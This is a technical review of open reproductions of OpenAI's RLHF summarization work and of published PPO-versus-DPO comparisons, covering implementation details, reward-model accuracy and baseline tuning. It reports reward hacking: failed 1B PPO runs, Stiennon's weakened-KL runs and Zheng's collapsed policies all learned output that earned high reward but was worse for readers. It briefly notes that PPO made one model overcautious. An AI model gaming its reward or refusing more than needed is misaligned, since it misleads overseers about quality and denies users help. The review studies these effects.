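Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003 for every stage of training, although a single rate probably suits some model sizes better than others. Stiennon and colleagues had searched over at least seven learning rates for the supervised models and the reward models, trained each reward model with three to ten seeds, and kept the best. Huang and colleagues published every run, including the failures, so readers can see how often the recipe goes wrong.

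PPO trained on one million summaries, 512 per round. It made four passes over each round, with the whole round as one minibatch, for a total of about 7,800 gradient steps. The other settings follow the 2020 paper where it states them, including a KL weight β of 0.05. The program also clips the value function, contrary to the advice from the large robot sweep. For the evaluation, GPT-3.5 chose between each model's summary and the reference, shown in random order.

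### How a summary ends

The reward model outputs a number at every token, but Huang and colleagues train it only on the output at the EOS token. The other outputs are almost always negative and mean nothing. For one summary by a 1B model, the outputs start with −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85, reach 0.24 at the closing question mark, and end at 0.65 at the EOS token. Reading the score one token early would give 0.24, and reading it a few tokens earlier would give about −4.

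The program finds the EOS token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one position. This works only if padding and EOS use different tokens. If they share one, the first "padding" token is the EOS token itself, and stepping back lands on the last token of the summary. Sharing the token can also leave the supervised model unable to stop, as described earlier. Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token and report that their trained models always learned to end their summaries.

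A summary without an EOS token has no valid score. OpenAI's released model never has this problem, because its summaries always end within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that a procedure they call the "EOS trick" is responsible:

1. The program always samples 48 tokens (53 with Pythia's tokenizer), even if the model produces an EOS token earlier.
2. It replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding.
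3. It passes the result to the reward model. If there is no EOS token, the score is −1.

They can point to OpenAI's released code for the sampling and the truncation. The −1 is a guess, based on the 2019 program.

The 2019 program rescaled its scores so that −1 was a bad score. The 2020 recipe only shifts them to center the reference summaries on zero, and the supervised model can score well below −1. In two examples from the N+ paper, finished summaries by a 1B supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 on the 6.9B reward model. On posts like these, a policy would at first gain by never finishing, since an unfinished summary scores −1. The trained models finished anyway, and the PPO summaries of the same two posts scored 2.9 and 1.3. The supervised model may produce unfinished summaries so rarely that PPO has little to reinforce before the finished ones improve. Huang and colleagues did not test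 scores other than −1 for unfinished summaries.

Without the shift, the fixed score of −1 would be a harsh penalty in one run and a mild one in another, because each training run leaves the reward model's scores at an arbitrary level. As far as the published figures show, the average score on the validation summaries before the shift was 4.8 for the 6.9B models and 0.9 for the 2.8B models, and it varied by about 2.4 between seeds at 2.8B.

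### Ratios of 1

Dropout would keep PPO's probability ratios from starting at 1, because different units are switched off when the model writes a token and when the program recomputes that token's log-probability. If the log-probability were −2.3 the first time and −2.1 the second, the ratio would be e^0.2, or 1.22, which is outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 even though no weight has changed. The same noise would enter the KL penalty, which also compares log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues therefore switched dropout off in all three steps.

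Their setup makes the ratio easy to check. With one minibatch per pass, every token of all 512 summaries should have a ratio of 1 throughout the first pass, apart from rounding. A forgotten temperature or a wrong token position would show up immediately, unless the program makes the same mistake both times it computes the log-probabilities. The check would also miss an EOS token left out of the loss, because the remaining ratios would still be 1.

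Padding texts on the left instead of the right should not change their scores, but rounding differences shifted the 6.9B reward model's average score by 0.0005.

### The value network and the new output layer

The 2019 program used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used two separate networks, because early updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy. They initialized the value network as a copy of the reward model, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

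At first, the copied value network predicts the score only at the EOS token. In the middle of a summary, it outputs the meaningless negative numbers described above. After training, it predicts the final score at every token. Huang and colleagues say that starting from a copy improves early updates, citing earlier work by Noukhovitch, one of the team. They did not compare this with the 2019 program's method of starting at zero.

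They also report a typo in the 2020 paper, a missing square root in the formula for the reward model's random starting weights, N(0, 1/(d + 1)). The formula is wrong only if its second number is the standard deviation. In this notation that number usually means the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and then the paper and OpenAI's code agree.

That reading would change the training a good deal, because in a model 2,048 units wide the starting weights would be about 0.0005 instead of 0.022. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so over the reward model's 1,450 steps, with the learning rate falling, each weight in the new layer can move by only about 0.002. At the right starting scale, the layer therefore stays close to its initial weights, and the rest of the network has to adapt to it. If the weights start too small, they stay small, which also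 keeps the differences between scores small.

### Which posts PPO trained on

To produce one million summaries from the 116,722 posts in the supervised training set, Huang and colleagues reshuffled the set each time they reached the end. They had made what they call "an educated guess" that OpenAI reused this set. According to an appendix to the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO on a larger set of 287,790 posts. PPO does not need reference summaries, so they kept posts with very short or long ones. OpenAI set aside 5% of the posts for validation and trained on each of the rest about 3.7 times, compared with about 8.6 times for Huang and colleagues. Nobody has measured whether this difference affects the summaries.

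### How accurate the reward models were

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the summary the labeler chose. The table shows averages over four seeds.

| Comparisons | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Reddit validation data | 0.628 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
| Batch 11 only | 0.508 | 0.603 | 0.653 |
| Batch 13 only | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.745 |
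| News articles | 0.627 | 0.665 | 0.686 |

A perfect score isn't possible, because OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 72% of the time on the training comparisons. On news articles, which the reward models never trained on, the results are close to OpenAI's 62.4% for the 1.3B model and 66.5% for the 6.7B model. This similarity is good evidence that Huang and colleagues built the reward models correctly, although the two teams may not have used exactly the same comparisons.

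OpenAI collected its labels in numbered batches, and reward model accuracy varies widely between them. The 1B model did no better than chance on batch 11 but was 77% accurate on batch 13, where it beat the 6.9B model. A researcher who validated only on batch 13 would conclude that smaller reward models are better. The batches differ in which models wrote the summaries. The training data contain 47 pairings of summary sources and the validation data contain 241, and according to OpenAI's repository, the batches after the tenth are mainly evaluation data. A published accuracy figure for this data set is therefore hard to interpret without the list of batches used.

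Huang and colleagues also sorted the comparisons by the labelers' confidence. The 6.9B model was accurate on the most confident labels, as expected, but also on the least confident, which they could not explain.

| Confidence recorded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the 6.9B model | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.674 | 0.589 | 0.581 | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.765 |

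The 2020 paper almost certainly contains the explanation. Labelers rated how sure they were that one summary was better than the other, "or the converse", on a nine-point scale. A 1 is therefore as confident as a 9 but favors the other summary, and answers near 5 are unsure. Accuracy falls from both ends of the scale toward the middle, as expected.

The team also compared the reward models' preferences with those of GPT-3.5. The 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with GPT-3.5 73% and 77% of the time. The 1B models agreed with it only about 40% of the time, which is below chance, even though they agreed with the human labelers 63% of the time. Because GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries, it may rate a 1B policy poorly even when that policy earns a high reward from its own reward model.

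### Win rates and the runs that failed

The PPO models improved with size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. The 80% figure can't be compared with the roughly 70% that OpenAI reported for its 6.7B model, because OpenAI used human judges.

Two of the four 1B runs failed. Their KL divergence from the supervised model rose to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One of the failed policies had learned to omit the spaces between words. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so a divergence of 85 means that a typical token was about five times as probable under the trained policy as under the supervised model.

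These runs achieved a higher total reward, which is what PPO maximizes, than the two runs that GPT-3.5 judged better. At β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, but the reward model's score had risen by more than that. The policies had learned to write text that the reward model scored highly but a reader would not. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same thing when they deliberately weakened the KL penalty. Their summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

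Half of the 1B runs failed with the same β and learning rate that worked at the larger sizes, so a single 1B run would have made the method look either working or broken, depending on the seed. Because of these failures, Huang and colleagues reproduced only part of the 2020 paper. Their larger models improved with scale, as OpenAI's did, but their experiment does not support OpenAI's best-known result, that a small model trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size.

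### Longer summaries win more often

Both teams' PPO models wrote longer summaries than their supervised models. Longer summaries can cover more of the post, so length alone may account for some of the gain in win rate. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their supervised and PPO models at 6.7B.

PPO lengthens summaries partly because the reward model is biased toward longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, the 6.7B reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

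To separate length from quality, Huang and colleagues computed the logarithm of the ratio of each summary's length to its reference's length. A 24-token summary with a 30-token reference gets −0.22, and one of equal length gets 0. They compared the win rates of two models at the same value. PPO beat supervised fine-tuning at every relative length, so length does not account for the whole improvement. PPO's own win rate rose with relative length, which could mean that GPT-3.5's judgments are biased toward long summaries or that longer summaries are better.

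A weakness of this method is that a PPO model rarely writes short summaries, and the posts for which it does may be unusual, perhaps because there is little to summarize. The comparison covers only the short summaries the models happen to write, and a model trained to write short ones might behave differently.

The 2019 program whitened the rewards in each minibatch. Huang and colleagues tried PPO with and without this step and found that the win rate was lower with whitening. But the summaries were also shorter, and at equal lengths the two versions did about equally well, so comparing only their win rates would be misleading.

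Huang and colleagues don't explain why whitening shortens summaries, but it may be because whitening can turn rewards of zero into small penalties. Suppose every summary in a batch has 40 tokens and a score of 4, and the KL penalty is zero. Each summary then has 39 rewards of 0 and a final reward of 4, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Whitening turns the zeros into −0.06 and the final reward into 6.35. Each extra token lowers the total reward by 0.06, so a summary ten tokens longer needs a final reward about 10% higher to make up the difference. When the average score is negative, as it may be early in training, the zeros become slightly positive and extra tokens raise the total. The effect on length would then depend on how soon the scores become positive.

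### The reward model inside DPO

A DPO-trained model can also score summaries, because a summary's reward under DPO can be computed from its probabilities under the trained and supervised models. Huang and colleagues used this implicit reward to compare DPO with ordinary reward modeling at predicting which summary the labeler chose. They trained the DPO models on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate, and set β to 0.05.

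DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on the validation data than the ordinary reward model at all three sizes, a finding that held across the four seeds. They suggest three possible causes:

- **Where the loss applies.** The ordinary reward model learns only from its output at the EOS token, while DPO's loss involves the probability of every token in the summary.
- **The β in DPO's loss.** The ordinary loss has no such setting. The team chose 0.05 to match PPO and did not try other values.
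- **Difficulty of optimization.** The ordinary reward model can make a large change to a score through its final layer. DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

The last two are connected because β sets how far the probabilities must move. To rate one summary a full point above another at β = 0.05, DPO has to change the difference between their log-probabilities by 1/0.05, or 20. If all of that change came from one 30-token summary, each of its tokens would have to become about twice as probable. At β = 0.5, the required change would be only 2. A different β or learning rate might therefore close some of the gap, and giving both methods identical settings does not guarantee a fair comparison.

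The result concerns how well each method predicts human choices. Other researchers have separately tested whether training with PPO or DPO produces better text by rerunning published comparisons.

### Earlier open reproductions

Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first to openly reproduce the "scaling behaviors" of the 2020 paper. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) had already claimed the "first known open-source replications" of several RLHF models, including OpenAI's summarizer, in their paper on *trlX*, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Their paper came out three months before the N+ paper, but the two reproductions measured different things.

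| | Stiennon and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Havrilla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sizes | 1.3B, 6.7B | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 440M, 1.4B, 6.9B, 20B |
| Reward model | Same size as the policy | Same size as the policy | One model of about 6B for all |
| PPO learning rate | 0.000015 and 0.000007 | 0.000003 | 0.000005 |
| Compared with | Reference summaries | Reference summaries | Supervised model of the same size |
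| Judges | People | GPT-3.5 | People |

Havrilla and colleagues report that people preferred the PPO summaries more than 70% of the time at the two largest model sizes. This is an earlier open reproduction of the basic finding that PPO improves on supervised fine-tuning, and using human judges is closer to OpenAI's method than using GPT-3.5. The win rates can't show how quality grows with size, because the baseline also improves with size. A 20B model that beats a 20B baseline 70% of the time may be far better than a 6.9B model with the same win rate against a 6.9B baseline. The experiment also can't show how reward models improve with size on this task, because every policy was trained with the same one. Huang and colleagues' claim to be first holds if "scaling behaviors" is taken literally, but they were not the first to reproduce the method in the open.

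The trlX team also trained models with ILQL, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of labeled summaries and generates none during training. These models wrote shorter summaries than the supervised baseline, but people still often preferred them. This is further evidence that models can improve on this task without writing longer summaries.

Smaller attempts came even earlier. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* trained PPO on prompts from the 6,447 validation posts and chose the final model by its average reward on the same posts, which favors overfitted models. Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* covers only the reward model, a small GPT-2 that reached slightly over 60% accuracy.

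Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial for trlX, includes its code, so its choices can be compared with those in the N+ paper. The tutorial uses the EOS token for padding and starts the value network from the supervised model rather than the reward model. It subtracts the score of each post's reference summary from the scores of other summaries of that post, whereas Huang and colleagues subtract one average from all scores. The difference doesn't change which summary of a given post scores highest.

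The largest difference is in the reward model's loss. The tutorial's code compares the two summaries' scores at every position from the first token where they differ to the last word of the longer one, then averages the results. A comment in the code wrongly describes it as using only the last value before the padding. If the preferred summary has 30 tokens and the other has 40, the last ten comparisons set the scores of real words against scores at the shorter summary's EOS token and padding. The loss leaves out the score at the longer summary's EOS token, where Huang and colleagues read the reward. Both programs implement the reward model from Stiennon and colleagues, but no one has published a test of how much the difference matters.

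The trlX paper also gives inconsistent settings. The KL weight for summarization is 0.005 in the text and 0.01 in the appendix. In the text, eight layers of the network stay trainable, while the appendix lists eight as frozen. Havrilla and colleagues found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, "significantly improves performance", but the appendix describes the same step as "a small boost". OpenAI's Baselines applied this reward scaling to simulated robots, and Huang and colleagues got their 6.9B models to work without it.

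## Published comparisons of preference-learning methods, rerun with a better PPO

Researchers who propose a new way to train language models on preferences usually compare it with a PPO model that they trained themselves or that somebody else released. The result can depend on code choices that their paper leaves out. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's summarizer, half of the 1B runs failed with settings that worked for larger models, and almost any method would have beaten one of those failed runs.

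The best-known comparison of this kind is in the DPO paper. Other groups have since compared DPO with more carefully tuned PPO implementations, and PPO did better in two of these studies.

### The PPO baselines in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, and the quality of the PPO baseline differed a great deal between them.

**Sentiment.** Models continued the openings of movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the training preferences and the final score. The group ran PPO with a public library's default settings and also ran its own version, with normalized rewards, further tuning and 1,024 answers per step. It trained PPO with four KL targets and DPO with four values of β, then plotted reward against KL divergence. DPO got more reward at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own score instead of a learned reward model. In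 that case PPO was trained on better information than DPO, and the two methods share an ideal solution, so PPO must have been optimizing poorly. The experiment can't show whether the algorithm or the remaining settings were at fault.

For summarization, DPO and PPO both started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. The appendix on the experimental set-up doesn't give the learning rate, KL weight or batch size for this PPO run.

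People also compared the two models' summaries directly and chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 64%. GPT-4, comparing the same two models, chose DPO 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when the prompt didn't mention concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's.

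The dialogue comparison had no working PPO baseline. The group tried a PPO model that somebody else had released for the same data, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat a pretrained 2.8B model with no fine-tuning. They instead used "best of 128", which draws 128 answers from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. Best of 128 is a sensible estimate of how much a reward model can improve answers, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so the result isn't direct evidence about PPO.

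### Which choices steadied PPO for language models

The plain PPO runs in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) failed in the same way as that released dialogue model. The reward kept rising and the losses converged, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers any better. The model had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored highly.

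Zheng's group found that it could detect the collapse from three other measurements: the KL divergence from the SFT model, the length of the answers, and their perplexity, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each token it writes. Collapsed models wrote longer answers with lower perplexity. The group then tracked these measurements while switching PPO's implementation details on and off in a 7B model, mostly on a subset of the group's Chinese preference data.

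| Choice | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reward scaling, as in Baselines | None visible |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | Steadier, but collapse probably only delayed |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping rewards; conflicted with value clipping |
| KL penalty on each token | Critical for long runs |
| Entropy bonus | Worked only with precise settings; a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
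| PPO's clipping range | Little effect |
| Global gradient clipping | No clear difference |
| Value network's starting weights | Reward model and SFT model gave similar results |
| Training the value network before PPO starts | Steadier |
| Skipping supervised fine-tuning | Training failed |

Reward scaling made no visible difference here, although Engstrom and colleagues had found that it helped on robot tasks. Normalization subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can change which behavior is best on robot tasks, but each answer from a language model gets exactly one score, so subtracting a constant shifts every answer's total equally. Tight clipping, however, loses information. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the program clips normalized scores at 0.3, every answer scoring above 2.45 receives the same reward.

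Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that the KL penalty made no significant difference. Zheng and colleagues point out that Anthropic used a weight of 0.001, while their own weight was 0.05. A divergence of 20 reduces the reward by 0.02 points at a weight of 0.001 and by 1 point at 0.05, so the two results don't conflict.

The group combined the choices it favored into a recipe called PPO-max. It normalizes and clips rewards using running statistics, adds the KL penalty, trains the value network in advance, clips the value loss and gradients, and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On harmful English prompts, people preferred its answers 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%.

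Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability rather than the best final performance. Their measurements also favor the KL penalty, because penalizing KL divergence naturally keeps it low. Still, human judgment confirmed the collapse, and their finding about PPO's clipping range agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' measurements on robots. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the PPO-max work but still attributes PPO's stability to its clipped objective.

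### Can DPO reward answers that nobody compared?

Zheng's group compared PPO-max with supervised models and ChatGPT, but not with DPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with DPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, beginning with a theoretical argument against DPO.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The SFT model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The only preference in the data is that A beats B. If DPO's model gives A probability *a* and B probability *b*, its loss is

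$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

DPO's loss is zero whenever *b* is zero, regardless of the probability the model gives C. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't reach this solution, because the KL penalty for writing something the SFT model never writes is infinite. Xu and colleagues conclude that every solution PPO can find also minimizes DPO's loss, but not the other way around.

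The second half of that conclusion depends on the zero probability. A language model gives every answer some probability, however small, and Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their proofs. Suppose the SFT model writes C 1% of the time and A and B 49.5% each, with β at 0.1. A reward model trained on the single comparison learns nothing about C. If it scores C 0.61 points above A, PPO's ideal policy also writes C nine times as often as A. More generally, any policy that minimizes DPO's loss is then the ideal PPO policy for some reward model that fits the preferences equally well. So the theorem doesn't show that DPO's objective is worse for real language models.

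PPO and DPO differ in which answers they use during training. PPO samples answers from the model being trained, so the KL penalty applies if the model starts to produce an answer outside the preference data. DPO computes probabilities only for answers in the preference data, so its loss doesn't directly control where the rest of the probability goes. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored answers outside its training data too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from shifting toward those answers.

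### Three changes that made PPO competitive on code

Xu and colleagues started from DeepSpeed-Chat, a public RLHF program, whose PPO already included value clipping and GAE. They then added three things, one after another:

- **Advantage normalization**, which is common in PPO programs for robots.
- **A larger batch.** The baseline used a batch size of 64, and the default in their final settings is 512.
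- **A moving reference model.** In place of the frozen SFT model, the KL penalty uses a reference that slowly follows the policy as an exponential moving average of its weights, so the penalty restrains sudden changes more than gradual drift.

They tested each addition on a dialogue task and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. For dialogue, a reward model not used in training scored the answers. The APPS columns show the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the CodeContest column shows the share that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

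| | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The changes hardly mattered on dialogue, where plain PPO already scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611. On code, they determined which method scored higher. Xu and colleagues' strongest DPO variant solved 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems, 16 percentage points more than plain PPO and 10 fewer than PPO with all the changes.

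The large batch probably helps on code because correct programs are rare. Code gets a reward of 10 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If 1% of answers pass, a batch of 64 contains no correct answer 53% of the time, and PPO learns nothing useful from that batch. With a batch of 512, this happens less than 1% of the time.

The moving reference complicates the comparison with ordinary DPO, which keeps its reference fixed. Some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the SFT model rather than from anything specific to PPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit to this too, since a fixed reference can keep the model too close to its starting point on hard tasks.

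### Where the ranking reversed, and how firmly

On CodeContest, PPO raised the pass rate from the SFT model's 15.2% to 22.4%, ahead of the 16.4% that DeepMind's larger AlphaCode model had achieved. For these figures, each model could generate 1,000 programs per problem but submit only ten. DPO scored 0%, and its model wrote meaningless code after one pass through the data. An iterated version of DPO, which repeatedly generates new programs and trains on pairs labeled by the tests, scored 3.2%.

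DPO's score of 0% shows that its training run broke, so it is weaker evidence against DPO than it looks. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's learning rate at 0.000001 and tuned only the batch size. They report in an appendix that other values of β made little difference on dialogue and APPS. They trained PPO for up to 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, but describe no such selection for DPO. Since the model DPO started from scored 15.2%, choosing the best checkpoint would have prevented a score of 0%. DPO was tuned too little in this comparison, and the DPO paper likewise documented too little tuning of its PPO baseline.

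On dialogue, GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's answers to 100 prompts, judging each pair in both orders, with inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in five. Human evaluators preferred PPO 45 to 29, with 26 ties, which makes a real but modest advantage for PPO more likely.

Results on a safety dataset show how much DPO depends on its starting model. Xu and colleagues prioritized safety over helpfulness in the answers, and they started from a model trained on general instructions, not on the safety data.

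| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after supervised training on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |

The main comparison for this model lists the last row as DPO's result, next to PPO's 1.69. This makes it look as though DPO made the model less helpful, when the filtering caused much of the drop. The version in the fourth row was more helpful than PPO, though far less safe. PPO trained without the pairs in which both answers were unsafe scored 5.88 on helpfulness and 92.6% on safety, so it still did better than DPO on the same data.

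The abstract's claim that PPO beats other methods "in all cases" is slightly too strong. A Llama 1 model gave safe answers 100% of the time after iterated DPO and 98.6% of the time after PPO. On APPS, PPO made the smallest code model slightly worse than its SFT version (29.4% against 30.0% on introductory problems), although it still beat iterated DPO.

### A smaller gap on general benchmarks

Automatic tests for code give PPO a perfect reward signal, but people's preferences never do. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods in the more usual setting, where models learn from preferences. They trained a 13B model, TÜLU 2, on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Each pair of DPO and PPO models used the same starting model and preferences. The starting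 model averaged 56.8 across the benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO won on all five, by 0.7 points on average. The near-tie on HH-RLHF contrasts with the clear dialogue gap Xu and colleagues found on the same dataset. But Xu's group asked which answer was more helpful, whereas most of Ivison's benchmarks check for specific correct behavior.

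Single datasets had large effects on some of the category averages. PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety on average, but that lead came from Chatbot Arena, whose preferences made both models less safe. DPO's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points less safe on average. PPO's average lead of 1.3 points in reasoning shrinks to 0.3 without Nectar. PPO was 2.5 points less truthful on average, mostly because of Nectar, where it trailed by 8 points. Its average lead of 2.9 points in coding is the most consistent, since PPO scored higher on every dataset.

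The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO models on 14 datasets, and the models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Comparing a DPO model trained on one dataset with a PPO model trained on another could easily produce a gap ten times larger than the one between the algorithms.

PPO's results also depend on its reward model, which DPO doesn't have. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same data raised accuracy on grade-school math from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. On RewardBench, which measures how well reward models pick the better answer, a 13B reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored 79.8 and one trained only on UltraFeedback scored 61.0. The UltraFeedback model still produced the policy with the higher overall average (62.2 against 61.6).

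### Dropping most of PPO

All of these studies improved PPO by adding to it or adjusting it. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian and colleagues argue that much of PPO is unnecessary for training language models on preferences, and return to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. Its update is the ordinary policy gradient for a whole answer:

$$\hat g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

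The baseline *b* replaces the value network. One way to get it without training anything is to sample several answers to the same prompt and, for each answer, average the rewards of the others. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the answer with reward 6 has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4. The answer with reward 1 has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. GRPO uses a similar average.

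Findings from other studies fit the argument that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF. Zheng and colleagues saw little effect from PPO's clipping range, and Engstrom and colleagues' robots often learned well without clipping. The value network matters more when rewards arrive throughout an episode, as they do for robots, than when one score arrives at the end. Xu and colleagues' ablation doesn't test the argument, since they never removed the value network. If the argument is right, published methods that beat PPO may have beaten a needlessly complicated baseline, and a stricter test would compare them with REINFORCE using several samples per prompt.

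### The case for DPO

DPO's main advantage is its lower cost. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much as DPO-style methods. PPO's 0.7-point lead may not justify the extra cost, especially when a team could spend the money on better data.

DPO also gives more consistent results than PPO. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained 8B models toward and against helpfulness with three random seeds, then subtracted one set of weights from the other to get a direction in weight space that represents helpfulness. The directions from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.999 for DPO and 0.257 for PPO, where 1 means the same direction. The PPO directions balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better but made the model overcautious. Because PPO varies this much, a comparison that uses a single PPO run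 is weaker evidence than one that uses a single DPO run.

*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, reports that PPO with the team's own Polish reward model did not improve on DPO. The team chose DPO-Positive, a variant that addresses a weakness in DPO's loss. The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's log-probability changes relative to the rejected answer's, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, with β at 0.1, suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 5, making it 148 times less probable, and lowers the rejected answer's by 25. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the model is now far less likely to write either answer. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. This drift may also explain the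 meaningless programs that DPO produced on CodeContest, although Xu and colleagues did not check.

Recent papers still disagree about how PPO and DPO rank, partly because they cite the older results loosely. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) says that PPO performs worse than DPO, citing only the 2023 DPO paper. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the comparison "nuanced" and cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. Their results don't support that, since PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, was as large as on any other. The paper also contrasts an 8% gain from better data with a 2.5% gain from PPO, but the 8% is the maximum gain in instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is the maximum gain in math.

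The evidence best supports a small advantage for well-tuned PPO on general preference data and a larger one on code with automatic tests. The size of the advantage on code will remain uncertain until someone tunes DPO as carefully as Xu and colleagues tuned PPO.

### Reading a published comparison

| Comparison | Method reported as better | How the group tuned PPO | Judge | Length control | Later result |
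|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, sentiment | DPO | Normalized rewards, four KL targets | Sentiment classifier | None reported | No direct rerun |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | DPO, 61% to 57% | Not described in the set-up appendix | GPT-4 and people | Judge's prompt asks for concision | No direct rerun |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | DPO equal to or better than best of 128 | No working PPO model | GPT-4 | None reported | PPO ahead in Xu's study, near-tie in Ivison's |
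| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | PPO, 42 wins to 30 | Three additions, best checkpoint | Reward model, GPT-4 and people | None reported | Near-tie in Ivison's study |
| Xu and colleagues, code | PPO, by a wide margin | Three additions, best checkpoint | Test cases | Not needed | No direct rerun |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, by 0.7 points | Varied the KL weight | 11 benchmarks | Matters for few of the benchmarks | Bielik's developers saw no gain from PPO |

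A reader can check most new comparisons against PPO in a few minutes:

- Find out whether the group trained a PPO model at all, and whether it started from the same SFT model and preference data as the new method.
- Compare PPO with the SFT model. PPO should beat it. Xu and colleagues' plain PPO solved 18.0% of problems when the SFT model solved 38.6%, which is a sign of a broken baseline and not of a weak algorithm.
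- Look for a best-of-N result with the same reward model. If picking the best of many SFT answers does much better than PPO, the reward model contains information that PPO failed to use.
- Count the settings the group tried for each method, and check whether it chose the best checkpoint for both.
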